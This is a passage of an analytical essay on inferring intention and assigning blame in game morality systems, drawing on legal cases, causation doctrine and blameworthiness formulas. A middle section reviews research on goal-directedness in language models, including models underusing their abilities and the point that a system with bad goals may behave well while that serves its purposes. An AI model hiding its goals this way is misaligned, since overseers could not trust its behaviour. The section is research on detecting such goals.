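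But the quotient measures how strongly an agent's behaviour favours an outcome, which can differ from what the agent is trying to achieve. A player who flees through the den because there is no other exit makes the ghouls' deaths as likely as a player who lures them there on purpose does, so both have a high quotient. A car built to drive fast would also have a high quotient if speed made collisions more likely, even if it wasn't designed to hit pedestrians.

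The quotient can also be too low. The malicious negotiator in the settlement case thought an agreement had a 5% chance of leading to a massacre. Suppose he could have raised the chance to 80% by secretly arming one side, but thought this too risky. His quotient is 0.05 / 0.80, or about 0.06, which counts as evidence that he did not intend a massacre, although Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that he did. If his only options were negotiating and staying at home, his quotient would be 1, but his scope of agency would be too small for any conclusion.

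Cano Córdoba and colleagues say their method gives only incomplete evidence of intention, partly because it leaves out what the agent believes. It also requires an accurate model of the environment and of how the agent would behave throughout it. A game engine can supply the model of the environment, but investigators of a real crash would have to build one.

### How evidence adds up

An observer who has estimated likelihoods still needs a prior, which should be low because hidden plans to kill are rare. Suppose that one player in 10,000 is planning to kill a particular villager without penalty. An observer sees a player buy the Frenzy spell, insult the villager, cast the spell, stay within reach and fight back. Suppose also that each act is five times as likely from a player with this plan as from an innocent one. The odds of a plan start at 1 to 9,999, and if the acts are independent, each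 one multiplies the odds by five.

| Acts seen | How much likelier under the plan | Probability of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.01% |
| 1 | 5 times | 0.05% |
| 2 | 25 times | 0.25% |
| 3 | 125 times | 1.2% |
| 4 | 625 times | 5.9% |
| 5 | 3,125 times | 24% |
| 8 | 390,625 times | 98% |

Each act alone is weak evidence. Together, the five acts raise the probability of guilt by a factor of more than 2,000, which is the main reason to link them. But the player is still probably innocent, and a system that punished everyone at this level of suspicion would be wrong about three times out of four.

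The multiplication also assumes that the acts are independent. Some innocent players may test every new spell on a villager they dislike, a routine that includes all five acts. Suppose that a player with the plan always performs each act and an innocent player does so 20% of the time, so each act alone is five times as likely under the plan. If 4% of innocent players follow the routine, about 4% of innocent players will perform all five acts. The whole sequence is then only 25 times as likely under the plan, and the probability of a plan is about 0.25%, roughly a hundredth of the earlier figure. An observer who looked at the acts one by one could not detect the mistake of treating them as independent.

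The remedy is to ask how often innocent agents produce the whole sequence, rather than how often they produce each step. A game company could count such sequences in its records. In a court case there may be no such records, so people have to judge whether some ordinary explanation could account for all the steps together.

### Three drowned brides and a hospital nurse

Two criminal trials show how this reasoning can succeed and fail. In *R v Smith* (1915), an English court tried George Joseph Smith for murdering Bessie Mundy, who had gone through a marriage ceremony with him in 1910 and drowned in her bath in 1912. Taken alone, her death could have been an accident, and the inquest had treated it as one. But Alice Burnham had drowned in her bath in 1913, and Margaret Lofty in 1914, each shortly after marrying Smith. The judge let the jury hear about both deaths. The jury convicted Smith,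 and the Court of Criminal Appeal upheld the use of this evidence.

The later deaths made an innocent explanation of Mundy's death much harder to believe, even though they had no causal connection with it. Adults very rarely drown in baths, and it is hard to think of a harmless habit that would cause three wives of the same man to do so. Smith also stood to gain money from each death, through a will or life insurance.

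Lucia de Berk was a nurse in The Hague. After a baby died in 2001, colleagues noticed how often she had been present when patients died or needed resuscitation. A statistician told the court that the probability of such a coincidence was 1 in 342 million. The court convicted her in 2003 and sentenced her to life in prison. After scientists and others campaigned for a review, the Dutch courts reopened the case and acquitted her in 2010.

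The calculation had several faults. The statistician had multiplied separate probabilities from different wards, which can make an ordinary record look suspicious. A nurse whose record has a probability of one half on each of ten wards would get a product of 1 in 1,024. He also treated all nurses as equally likely to encounter incidents, although their shifts and patients differ. Even a correct figure would have given the probability of the pattern if she was innocent, not the probability that she was innocent given the pattern. To calculate the second, the court would also have needed the prior probability that a nurse murders patients, which is very low.

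The list of incidents was unreliable too. Investigators looked for suspicious events when they already had a suspect, and they reclassified deaths that doctors had originally considered natural. An event was more likely to be considered suspicious if it happened on her shift, so her presence at suspicious events proved little. One ward had seven deaths in the three years before she arrived and six in the three years she worked there.

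The appeal court convicted her again in 2004, saying that it did not rely on the statistical calculation. Instead, it treated some poisonings as proven and used them to support weaker charges. The evidence for a poisoning was later discredited, and because the court had linked the cases, the other charges lost their support too.

Both cases began when somebody noticed a coincidence. In Smith's case, Burnham's father read about Lofty's death in a newspaper and went to the police. Everyone agreed that three women had drowned, but in de Berk's case it was uncertain whether anyone had committed a crime. Patients often die in hospital, and nurses are often there when they do, so routine nursing work could explain much of the pattern. There was also little separate evidence of a motive. Prosecutors cited diary entries in which de Berk mentioned a "compulsion", which she said referred to reading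 tarot cards.

A morality system could make the same mistake as de Berk's prosecutors if it searched a suspected player's history and marked every nearby death as suspicious. To avoid this, it should determine what counts as an incident without using information about who was present, and include incidents that happened when the suspect was elsewhere. It should also check that a death needs explaining before using it as evidence about another.

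### Does a machine have a goal to find?

Nobody doubted that Smith and de Berk, as people, had intentions, but it is less clear whether the same inference makes sense for a machine. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that current AI programs do not have intentions the way humans do. If liability depended on intention, people could escape it by having a program do the harmful thing. They propose that the law instead apply objective standards, such as reasonable care or a presumption that an actor intends the foreseeable results of its actions. The people who design, deploy and use the program would be responsible.

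This avoids searching for a hidden goal and would work well for the luring case, because a reasonable player would foresee what the creatures would do in the den. It is less useful for predicting what an agent will do next. A robot that knocks over a vase by accident and one that does so to break it may both have failed to take reasonable care, but only the second is likely to try again if the vase survives.

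MacDermott and colleagues defend talk of goals by following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may attribute mental states to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure of goal-directedness is how much better an observer can predict the system by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For example, a mouse can go left or right, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction based on a cheese-seeking goal scores −0.50 on a logarithmic scale, and a random guess scores −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets the maximum of 0.69, as does one that always runs away from it, because its behaviour is equally predictable and equally unlikely to be an accident.

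Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure is objective. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or simply to stop being hungry, and its run is consistent with all three. An observer can always describe a goal in finer detail, and the result depends on which description the observer chooses. The calculation also becomes much harder when two mice each respond to what they think the other will do. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

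A supporter of Dennett's view could accept much of this, since the measure is meant to show how well a goal fits an agent's behaviour. But the objection does mean that a morality system cannot state *the* goal of a player who cast the spell. It can report that "kill without penalty" predicts the player's acts better than "start a brawl". To choose between these two, it needs evidence from situations where they lead to different behaviour, such as when the villager is wounded and stops fighting. Finer distinctions, such as whether the player wanted the villager dead today or sometime this week, usually make no difference to the verdict.

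### Measuring goals in language models

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to language models. A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it is not using the ability it has, and only the second kind of failure suggests that it may be pursuing something else. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

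goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use of abilities − random)

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 cm, the model's abilities would allow 18 cm, and it builds towers of 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is 2/3, because it achieves 2 cm of the 3 cm improvement over random choice that its abilities would allow. To estimate what a model could achieve, the researchers tested it separately on parts of the task, such as estimating the height of a block from inexact measurements.

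Every model tested took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but its performance still fell short of what its abilities allowed. The tests date from March and April 2025 and the models are now old, so the individual scores matter less than the method. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the tests capture a fairly stable trait.

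Everitt and colleagues' method tests only the goal stated in the instructions, so a low score does not show what else a model might be pursuing. They point out that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short or finish quickly, which would conflict with careful measurement. To find a hidden goal, someone would have to guess what it might be and test for it.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that some of an agent's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour, however much of it an observer has seen. They assume that the agent acts on an internal model of the world and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions where it has been observed. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the results depend partly on the patient's blood pressure. They construct two internal models that agree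 on everything observed but differ on patients whose blood pressure another drug has fixed at a certain level. Under one model, the first treatment succeeds for 20% of these patients and the second for 80%. Under the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. The AI's choice would therefore depend on which model it has, which observers cannot determine.

They also prove that behaviour alone cannot reveal how harmful an agent believes its decisions to be, which makes blameworthiness harder to judge. If two negotiators with different expectations of a massacre have behaved identically so far, a longer record of the same kind of behaviour may not tell them apart.

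One approach is to examine the agent's internal workings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that had to find its way to a goal square on a grid. They give two reasons for not relying on behaviour: an agent may fail because it lacks ability, and a system with bad goals may behave well while that serves its purposes.

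Their behavioural tests also show how an observer could infer the wrong goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached its destination. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. An observer using inverse planning might conclude that the model wanted the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

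The researchers trained small programs called probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The best probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. The reconstructed maps were imprecise but usually placed the model and its destination close to their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal were therefore consistent with the model pursuing it sensibly using a faulty map.

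A probe could also predict the model's next move from activations recorded just after the model finished reasoning. It was correct 66% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Longer plans were much harder to recover. The best probe predicted seven moves in a row only 3.8% of the time, though random guessing would almost never succeed.

A map read from a machine would give a morality system valuable evidence of what the machine believed, but Arghal and colleagues have not yet shown that the model uses the map they read. When they altered activations in single layers, at the points in the text where the probes had found the map, the model's choices did not change. Its choices changed only when they altered all the layers at once, at other points in the text.

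## How do earlier outcomes change the moral weight of a later act?

An observer who knows what an agent believed and wanted must still decide how much each act should count against it, and that can depend on what happened earlier. A player who kills an attacker may have provoked the attack, and a negotiator who brokers a second peace may have seen the first one end in a massacre. Casas-Roma and Arnedo-Moreno wanted morality systems to take earlier events into account, but left open how those events should change an act's moral weight. Criminal lawyers have studied part of this question closely, because defendants sometimes create the circumstances they later plead as a defence.

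### Excuses that the agent made

In *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, Robinson (1985) compared American rules for defendants who had created the circumstances they relied on as a defence. Most of the rules took the defence away, but they differed on when.

Under the strictest rules, people lost a defence if they had causally contributed in any way to the situation that made them need it. Colorado let people plead that they had chosen the lesser of two evils only if no conduct of their own had led to the situation. If a camper's faulty muffler started a forest fire and the camper burned a field as a firebreak, the camper would have had no defence to a charge of arson, even if the forest fire was nobody's fault. Some rules on self-defence were just as odd when read literally. A man would have had no right to fight back against a neighbour who attacked him over his choice of house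 paint.

Other rules denied the defence only to people who were at fault. Robinson objected that it is unclear what the person must be at fault about. The camper may have been careless about the muffler, about the chance of a spark, or about the chance that a fire would threaten a town and make a firebreak necessary. These rules also treat a careless camper like one who set the forest alight on purpose, since both lose the defence and are therefore guilty of burning the firebreak intentionally.

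Many states had a narrower rule for people who provoke an attack to get an excuse to hurt the attacker. This describes the spell trick well. But someone who provokes a fist fight and unexpectedly faces deadly force could lose self-defence as a defence to murder, while someone who knowingly risks having to kill, without wanting to, keeps it completely.

Robinson proposed keeping the defence for the later act and basing liability on the earlier one. A court would ask what the defendant intended, foresaw or should have foreseen about the eventual offence *when creating the conditions for it*. The table applies the rules to three players who enrage a villager and then have to kill the villager to save themselves.

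| Rule | Player who casts the spell in order to kill | Prankster who knows it may end in a killing | Player whose spell hits the villager by pure accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivion's rule | No crime | No crime | No crime |
| Any contribution removes the defence | Murder | Murder | Murder |
| Any fault removes the defence | Murder | Murder | No crime |
| Only provoking in order to harm removes it | Murder | No crime | No crime |
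| Robinson's proposal | Intentional killing, through the spell | Reckless killing, through the spell | No crime |

Only Robinson's proposal distinguishes all three players. In the notation used earlier for Oblivion, it keeps *v*(kill, villager hostile) at 0 and moves the penalty to *v*(cast the spell, villager peaceful). The system must first find the spell by tracing the causes of the justification.

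Robinson argues for keeping the defence mainly through the example of a schemer who sets a forest fire that threatens a town so that he can burn his enemy's farm as a firebreak. Once the fire is spreading, the town needs the firebreak, whoever started the fire. Denying the schemer a defence would give him less reason to burn the farm and allow its owner to lawfully stop him. It would also make his act wrong even though a neighbour who helped him burn the same field would be acting rightly. Robinson avoids these problems by keeping the defence for burning the farm and holding the schemer liable for starting the fire with this plan in mind.

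A similar problem arises with the Frenzy spell, because the enraged villager attacks everyone in sight. Denying the player any right to use force would discourage the person who may be best placed to protect the others. Robinson's proposal also covers a schemer whose plan leads someone else to burn the firebreak. It could therefore apply to a player who enrages a guard and lets the townspeople kill him, though the townspeople's choices might reduce the player's responsibility.

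The first step doesn't have to be a crime. Robinson imagined a man who writes to the owner of a stolen watch, falsely claiming to have it. He knows the owner's violent temper will lead to an attack, and he plans to kill the owner in self-defence. Sending the letter is lawful, but Robinson was inclined to hold the writer liable for murder, or at least attempted murder, because of the plan behind it. Similarly, Oblivion's rules would not have to classify the spell as a crime in every case, but they would have to take into account why the player cast it.

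This is also the proposal's main weakness. Robinson admitted that it would complicate a jury's work, since jurors would have to judge what a defendant had thought about an offence before it happened. A program can easily handle the extra steps, but it has just as little evidence about the agent's state of mind.

### Is there a problem to solve?

Alexander (2013), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, called this a "theoretical non-problem". He judges people's culpability each time they act, so they can be culpable at one time and blameless at the next. In his example, Alice wants to flood Ben's farm. She blows up a dam, endangering a town, and then opens a valve that sends the water over the farm instead. Opening the valve was right because it saved the town, but Alice is still guilty because she blew up the dam in order to flood the farm.

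In cases of self-defence, Alexander puts great weight on whether the attacker is to blame. A gunman who taunts a farmer into drawing a weapon keeps his right to shoot, even if he hoped the farmer would draw, because the farmer's violence is a culpable response to an insult. But suppose Bertha writes to Ben that she will kill him on sight, hoping he will draw first when they meet. Ben draws, believing he is defending himself, and Bertha shoots him. She has at most an excuse for the shooting, and she is highly culpable for the letter.

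The enraged villager is like Ben, and even less to blame, because the spell controls the villager's behaviour. On Alexander's view, a player who cast the spell in order to kill is therefore in Bertha's position. A player who used only insults would be closer to the gunman. Alexander thinks such a player could justifiably fight back against a murderous attack, and is unsure whether the provocation was culpable at all. Robinson is stricter about the false letter, although the watch's owner also attacks without justification. Judging each act at its own time, as Alexander does, removes the apparent paradox, but it doesn't settle how much an attacker's own fault reduces the provoker's.

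Ferzan (2013), in *Provocateurs*, denies that one principle can cover every self-made defence. She argues that provokers forfeit the right to defend themselves because they start the fight, if they realise they are risking an attack and have no justification or excuse for doing so. If we extend her view to the spell case, killing the villager is itself wrong, and a morality system should penalise the killing, either instead of the spell or in addition to it. Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, writes that criminal law mostly denies the defence to people who contrive it, while most theorists would grant the defence and punish the contriving.

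The choice makes little difference to the final score of a player who planned the killing, but it matters more for an agent that has cast the spell and must decide what to do next. If the villager is about to kill a bystander, Robinson's and Alexander's approach gives better guidance, because under it the agent should stop the attack. Ferzan's position is more attractive when only the player is in danger, since it is hard to see why an innocent villager should die for the player's prank. The player could at least try to run first. Many of the states in Robinson's survey restored the right of self-defence to someone who started a fight, then withdrew and let the attacker know. An enraged villager couldn't understand this, but a program could still check whether the player tried to get away.

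### Learning from a massacre

An earlier outcome can also change a later act's weight by changing what the agent has reason to expect. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of blameworthiness shows by how much. To find how far an agent deserves blame for an outcome after doing *a*, compare *a* with an alternative *b*:

δ = max(0, P(outcome if *a*) − P(outcome if *b*))

degree of blameworthiness = δ × (*N* − max(*c*(*b*) − *c*(*a*), 0)) / *N*

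Here δ is how much more likely *a* made the outcome. The costs of the two acts to the agent, such as effort or danger, are *c*(*a*) and *c*(*b*). *N* is a number larger than any of these costs, and the larger it is, the less the costs reduce the blame. If there are several alternatives, the degree of blame is the highest result among them.

Suppose that six people will die if an agent does nothing. If the agent pulls a lever, five will still die, but the sixth will have only a 20% chance of dying. An agent who does nothing gets no blame for the five deaths, because they were unavoidable. If pulling the lever requires no sacrifice, the agent's degree of blame for the sixth death is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the only way to save someone is to give up one's own life, δ (the reduction in the probability of death) may be 1, but the size of the sacrifice can reduce the blame almost to zero.

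Suppose the player in the settlement case brokers two agreements, the second at another tower with the same ghoul leader. Before the first, the player reasonably believes that a massacre has a 5% chance with an agreement and a 1% chance without one. If negotiating and walking away are equally burdensome, the degree of blameworthiness for a massacre is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. After the first massacre, the estimate for another agreement rises to 60%. Even if the second negotiation is word for word the same as the first, its degree of blameworthiness is 0.60 − 0.01 = 0.59.

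Costs can reduce this figure. If walking away would cost the player 4 more than negotiating and *N* is 10, the result is 0.59 × 0.6, or about 0.35. If *N* is 100, the result is about 0.57. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the choice of *N* to whoever makes the judgement and expect it to vary with the situation.

A jump from 5% to 60% after one event may look excessive, but it can be reasonable. Suppose that 3% of ghoul leaders secretly plan a massacre and succeed 97% of the time, while under other leaders a massacre happens 2% of the time. The chance for a leader the player knows nothing about is

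0.03 × 0.97 + 0.97 × 0.02 ≈ 0.05

After a massacre, there is a 60% chance that this leader planned it, so the chance of another under the same leader is

0.60 × 0.97 + 0.40 × 0.02 ≈ 0.59

With a different leader, the estimate would stay at about 5% unless the first massacre was also evidence about ghouls or agreements in general. A morality system that raised the penalty for every later negotiation would treat the player as generally suspect, even though the player had learnt only about one leader.

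It also matters what the massacre shows about the alternative.

| What the player has reason to believe | Chance of a massacre with an agreement | Chance without one | Degree of blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massacres are rare | 5% | 1% | 0.04 |
| This leader uses agreements to get inside | 60% | 1% | 0.59 |
| This leader will get inside anyway | 60% | 55% | 0.05 |

In the last row a massacre is very likely, but negotiating makes little difference to it, so the negotiator deserves little blame for it.

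The number measures blame for a single outcome, not for the act as a whole. By the same formula, someone who diverts a trolley from five people to one is fully blameworthy for the one death, although most people think diverting it is reasonable. The second agreement could score 0.59 for the massacre and still be the best choice, if refusing it would lead to a siege that killed more people. The formula also does not account for intention, so a negotiator who hoped for a massacre would get the same 0.04 for the first agreement as an honest negotiator.

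### Whose probabilities?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would sometimes use the probabilities an agent *should* have had instead of the agent's own. For example, a driver who has drunk several beers may sincerely think an accident unlikely, and a doctor who was too lazy to read a drug's warnings may sincerely believe it is safe for a patient with a heart condition. Their formula works with whichever set of probabilities the judge considers appropriate.

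For the second agreement, this choice can change the result from 0.04 to 0.59. A player who never went back to the first tower may still believe the risk is 5%, but if a responsible negotiator would have gone back to check, the right figure is 60%.

Going further and using everything the judge knows would be a mistake. In a later discussion of risk, Alexander points out that someone who knows where the bullet is in Russian roulette will estimate the danger differently from someone who doesn't. For an observer who knows everything that will affect the result, every risk is either one or zero. A game engine has nearly all of this information. If the script of Fallout 3 makes the massacre follow every agreement, the engine's probability of a massacre is 1, and the honest negotiator's degree of blameworthiness is 1 − 0 = 1. The engine must therefore set aside most of its information and estimate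 the risk from what a careful player could have found out.

### Having to undo a danger

Creating a danger can also turn a permissible omission into a wrong. Once Alice has blown up the dam, she has a duty to open the valve. Alexander notes that criminal law imposes a duty to rescue on several grounds, and one is having caused the person's peril. If Alice had left the valve shut, she would have been guilty of knowingly causing the deaths in the town. Robinson reasons similarly about the schemer who starts a forest fire and then doesn't burn the firebreak. The schemer may be liable for the town's destruction because he created the danger and could have averted it at little risk to himself.

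The duty need not depend on earlier wrongdoing. Under the Model Penal Code, a model statute that many American states have drawn on, a person who starts a fire commits an offence if they know it is endangering lives or a substantial amount of property and fail to take reasonable steps to put it out. As Robinson describes it, the offence concerns what the person does after learning of the danger, so someone who started the fire by accident could commit it.

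This helps in judging players who had no bad intention at the start. The player whose spell hit the villager by accident should warn people nearby or lead the villager away from them. The player who fled through the ghouls' den because there was no other exit may have been justified in running, but once safe should go back to help or raise the alarm, if they can do so without great risk. A player who had lured the creatures there to kill the ghouls would not want to do either. The honest negotiator who hears that the ghoul leader is planning violence should warn the residents.

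Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula does not include this duty. Suppose the chance of a massacre is 60% if nobody warns the residents and 20% if somebody does. Then δ is 0.4 for anyone who stays silent, whether the negotiator or a passing trader who overheard the plan. But the negotiator helped bring the ghouls into the tower, and that seems to matter.

A designer could represent it by setting a higher *N* for the negotiator, so that costs excuse the negotiator less than the trader. Suppose warning the residents has a cost of 4. With an *N* of 5, the trader's degree of blameworthiness is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. With an *N* of 40, the negotiator's is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. These values are arbitrary, but the program would need a record of who created the danger to justify using a different *N* for each.

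Alexander adds that the duty neither requires nor permits a rescue that would be a greater evil than the harm it prevents. For example, a parent may not save a child by diverting a trolley onto five workers. It is harder to say how much of their own safety a person must give up. Alexander writes that someone who tricks an innocent person into attacking them can avert the danger they have created only by not defending themselves. Yet he still allows Bertha an excuse for shooting Ben, so he does not conclude that the law should punish her for refusing to die.

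### Acting without control or knowledge

An earlier choice can leave an agent unable to control a later act or unaware of what it is doing. Philosophers call the search for that choice "tracing". Alexander's example is Decina, an epileptic driver who has a seizure and crashes. During the seizure, Decina is no more responsible for the car than a passenger would be. But if he knew that driving without his medication created a substantial risk of a seizure, he was culpable when he set off.

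A Kentucky court refused to reason this way in *Fain v. Commonwealth* (1879). The defendant, who claimed to have a disorder that made him violent when woken, had fallen asleep in the public room of a hotel with a weapon on him and then killed someone. The court thought he deserved some punishment for going to sleep there, but knew of no law that allowed it. Robinson would convict him of reckless homicide because he knew of his disorder when he lay down with the weapon.

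Tracing works similarly for ignorance. Robinson describes a police officer with poor eyesight who decides not to wear his glasses on duty. He later mistakes a suspect's actions for a threat with a gun and kills him. To judge the officer, we should ask whether he realised, when he left his glasses off, that he might make this kind of fatal mistake. Asking whether he sincerely believed he saw a gun misses his main fault.

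Responsibility cannot be traced to an earlier choice by the enraged villager, who did nothing to bring about the loss of control. A villager who knowingly drank a rage potion before going to market would be in Decina's position.

The main difficulty with tracing blame back to an earlier choice is that people often can't foresee the later harm when they make that choice. In Robinson's example of addiction, blaming someone's first drink for a crime years later would require them to have foreseen that drinking would make them an addict, that addiction would make them drink uncontrollably, and that they would then commit such a crime. Robinson thinks such foresight is very unlikely. If the person also lacked control when committing the crime, there may be no culpable choice to trace the blame to.

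One response is to require less detailed foresight. Decina could not have known which street he would crash in or whom he would hit, but it seems to be enough that he could foresee that a seizure at the wheel might injure somebody. But the description of the foreseeable harm can become too broad. Robinson rejects the common idea that anyone who gets drunk thereby risks every kind of harm that may follow. He contrasts a man who knows that he always beats his wife after drinking, and gets drunk in order to kill her, with one who has no idea that he might be violent. The first man is guilty of murder, even if he is unaware of what he is doing by the time he kills her. The second is guilty of negligent homicide at most, and perhaps of no homicide offence. The first man's case also shows that agents can learn about themselves from earlier outcomes. Similarly, a prankster who has already killed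 one enraged villager has less reason to expect the next prank to end harmlessly.

Tracing can give a very different result from asking what the agent should have believed. If we judge the player who never checked what happened at the first tower by what a careful negotiator would have known, brokering the second agreement scores 0.59. Tracing instead starts from the decision not to check, when the player had reason to think a massacre was only 5% likely.

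If the player doesn't check, the chance of a massacre at the second tower is about 5%, because the player knows no more than before. If the player does check, there is a 95% chance that they find the peace has held. That makes the leader look safer, and the risk at the second tower falls to about 2%. In the other 5% of cases, the player discovers the massacre and makes no second agreement, so the risk is 1%. Checking therefore reduces the overall risk from about 5% to about 2%, so the degree of blameworthiness for not checking is about 0.03.

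The gap between 0.59 and 0.03 reflects a real disagreement about negligence. Judging people by what they should have known means treating the careless player almost as if they had known about the massacre. Under tracing, the player is to blame only for the carelessness and the risk it created. Tracing seems fairer to a player who had no reason to suspect anything. But if the player had heard rumours of violence and stayed away to avoid confirming them, the risk of not checking would have been much higher, and the two figures would be closer.

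### Outcomes that were only bad luck

The first massacre makes the second agreement more blameworthy, but not the first. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use probabilities from before the act, so the first agreement scores 0.04 whether or not the peace holds. A program could easily get this wrong by keeping only its latest estimate of the risk and rescoring the history with it, which would give the first agreement 0.59 as well. The program needs a record of what the agent could have known at each step.

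The problem of moral luck is a long-standing dispute about whether an act's results can affect how much blame it deserves. If two negotiators take the same foreseeable risk for the same poor reasons, one agreement may lead to a massacre while the other holds, a difference neither negotiator controls. Alexander would blame them equally because he thinks culpability depends on the risks people believe they are imposing and their reasons for imposing them.

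Robinson gives results more weight. If a man asks a hypnotist to make him kill his wife, Robinson would convict him of attempted murder if the hypnotist goes to the police, and of murder if the killing takes place. He thinks people who manufacture a defence should be liable for more than an attempt, both because they have caused a real harm and because criminals could otherwise use the trick to limit their liability. The second reason assumes that attempts deserve less punishment, which is the point in dispute. The first is stronger. One negotiator's recklessness has killed people, and it can seem wrong to tell the survivors that this makes no difference to what the negotiator deserves.

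Some of that reaction may concern things other than blame. The negotiator whose agreement failed is causally responsible for a massacre, and may owe the survivors help or an explanation that the lucky negotiator does not owe anyone.

Alexander and Robinson disagree about people who were already at fault. Neither would blame the honest negotiator for a massacre that no careful person could have foreseen. Someone who believes more strongly in moral luck might say that the deaths worsen even a blameless negotiator's record, and many people in that position would feel terrible. But a system that turned this feeling into a penalty would punish an agent for making the best available choice, and the agent could avoid such penalties only by never trying to broker a peace.

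## Does another agent's choice in the middle break the link?

The player in the luring case never touches a ghoul. Hostile creatures do the killing, so a player accused of it could blame them. Courts accept a version of this defence, but only for some kinds of intermediary.

The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the principle its best-known form in 1959. Suppose one person creates a situation and a second person, who is not working with the first, exploits it. If the second person's act is "free, deliberate, and informed", it normally relieves the first of responsibility for the result. Lawyers call the second act a *novus actus interveniens* (new intervening act) and say it breaks the chain of causation. The first person still contributed to the outcome, but it counts as the second person's doing.

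Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005) gives the example of someone who wrongfully blocks a path, so that a walker has to take a more dangerous route beside a canal. The person who blocked the path caused the injury if the walker falls in, but if a passer-by deliberately throws the walker in, we would naturally attribute the injury to the passer-by. Honoré defends this limit partly by arguing that without it, we would have to share our successes and failures with everyone who made them possible. A student's exam result, for example, would belong equally to the parents, the teacher and the doctor.

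The principle also limits how far back along a causal chain we can trace responsibility. For example, the player's free and informed decision to cast the Frenzy spell breaks the link between the merchant who sold it and the killing.

### Intermediaries who do not break the link

*Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) quotes the criminal lawyer Glanville Williams on when a second person's choice breaks the link. In his view, it does so only if that person is old enough to be responsible, of sound mind, fully aware of what they are doing, and under no pressure that the first person created.

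The creatures in the ghouls' den don't break the link, because beasts were never capable of responsible choice. A later encyclopedia entry, also called *Causation in the Law* and hosted on the website of the legal philosopher John Gardner, explains that criminal courts treat killing by a spring-gun or a man-trap as direct killing, even if the mechanism leaves something to chance. The creatures are a mechanism of this kind, so the possibility that the ghouls could have won the fight doesn't excuse the player.

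The enraged villager does not meet the condition of having a sound mind. Lawyers call people in this position "innocent agents", and the entry's examples include people whom someone has hypnotised, or drugged to make them more aggressive. A spell that raises a villager's Aggression score is almost the same. If the villager kills a bystander, the player has in effect killed the bystander. In the spell case, the villager's attack is not a free choice, so it does not break the link between the player and the danger that later serves as an excuse.

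A program that stored "can choose freely" as a fixed property of each type of character would misjudge the villager, because the spell takes that ability away. The program would have to check whether the villager could choose freely at the moment of the attack.

To see the other exceptions, suppose that the player uses human raiders instead of creatures.

| What the player does | Does the raiders' choice break the link? |
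|---|---|
| Falsely tells them that the ghouls have kidnapped a child | No, because the player deceived them |
| Threatens to kill them unless they attack | No, because the player coerced them |
| Pays them to attack | The raiders are the principals and the player is their accomplice |
| Truthfully mentions where the ghouls live, and leaves | Yes, on Hart and Honoré's principle |

An accomplice is responsible for an outcome through someone else's act. This separate route to responsibility doesn't imply less blame, because the person who pays for a killing may be worse than the person who carries it out. The player's part doesn't reduce the raiders' part either. *Causation in the Law* notes that a hired killer contributes just as much to the death as if nobody had hired them.

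The entry also suggests why some free choices leave the link intact. People bear more of the risk of another person's act when they give that person a reason for it than when they merely give an opportunity. Someone who stabs a man gives doctors a reason to operate, and ordinary mistakes in treatment usually do not break the link. A burglar whose crime brings a police officer to the house gives the officer only an opportunity to steal a wallet.

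### Choices that the plan relied on

The result in the last row of the table is hard to accept if the player mentioned the den because the raiders hate ghouls and would be sure to attack. Under a strict application of Hart and Honoré's principle, this player is not responsible for the attack unless the rules on accomplices apply.

*Novus Actus and Beyond* argues that the principle doesn't fit what courts actually decide. When a police officer shoots at a suspect and kills the person the suspect is using as a shield, the officer's act may be voluntary and careless enough for a civil court to award damages, but the suspect is still responsible for the death. In *Field*, a recent English case, a man who had been named in his victim's will secretly drugged the victim for months to make him doubt his own sanity. He then encouraged the victim to drink large amounts of whisky, which killed him in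 combination with a sedative. The Court of Appeal upheld the murder conviction. It treated the victim's decision to drink as uninformed because he did not know why the man was offering him whisky, even though he knew that it was whisky and how strong it was.

The article prefers the philosopher Joel Feinberg's approach, which holds that one person can cause another's voluntary act. The more predictable the second person's response, the less likely it is to break the link. The strength of the first person's push also matters, because the slighter it is, the more the second person's own character explains the act. However, if the first person knowingly exploits the second's weakness, the fact that a slight push was enough is no excuse.

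Intention matters too. Lawyers have a saying that intended consequences are never too remote. The article's justification is that an outcome nobody could foresee gives a person no reason to hold back, but someone trying to bring about a forbidden outcome already has such a reason, however unlikely success is.

On this approach, the player who sets the raiders on the ghouls remains responsible. So does the player who enrages a guard to get the townspeople to kill him, because the player counted on the townspeople's choice, even though they made it freely.

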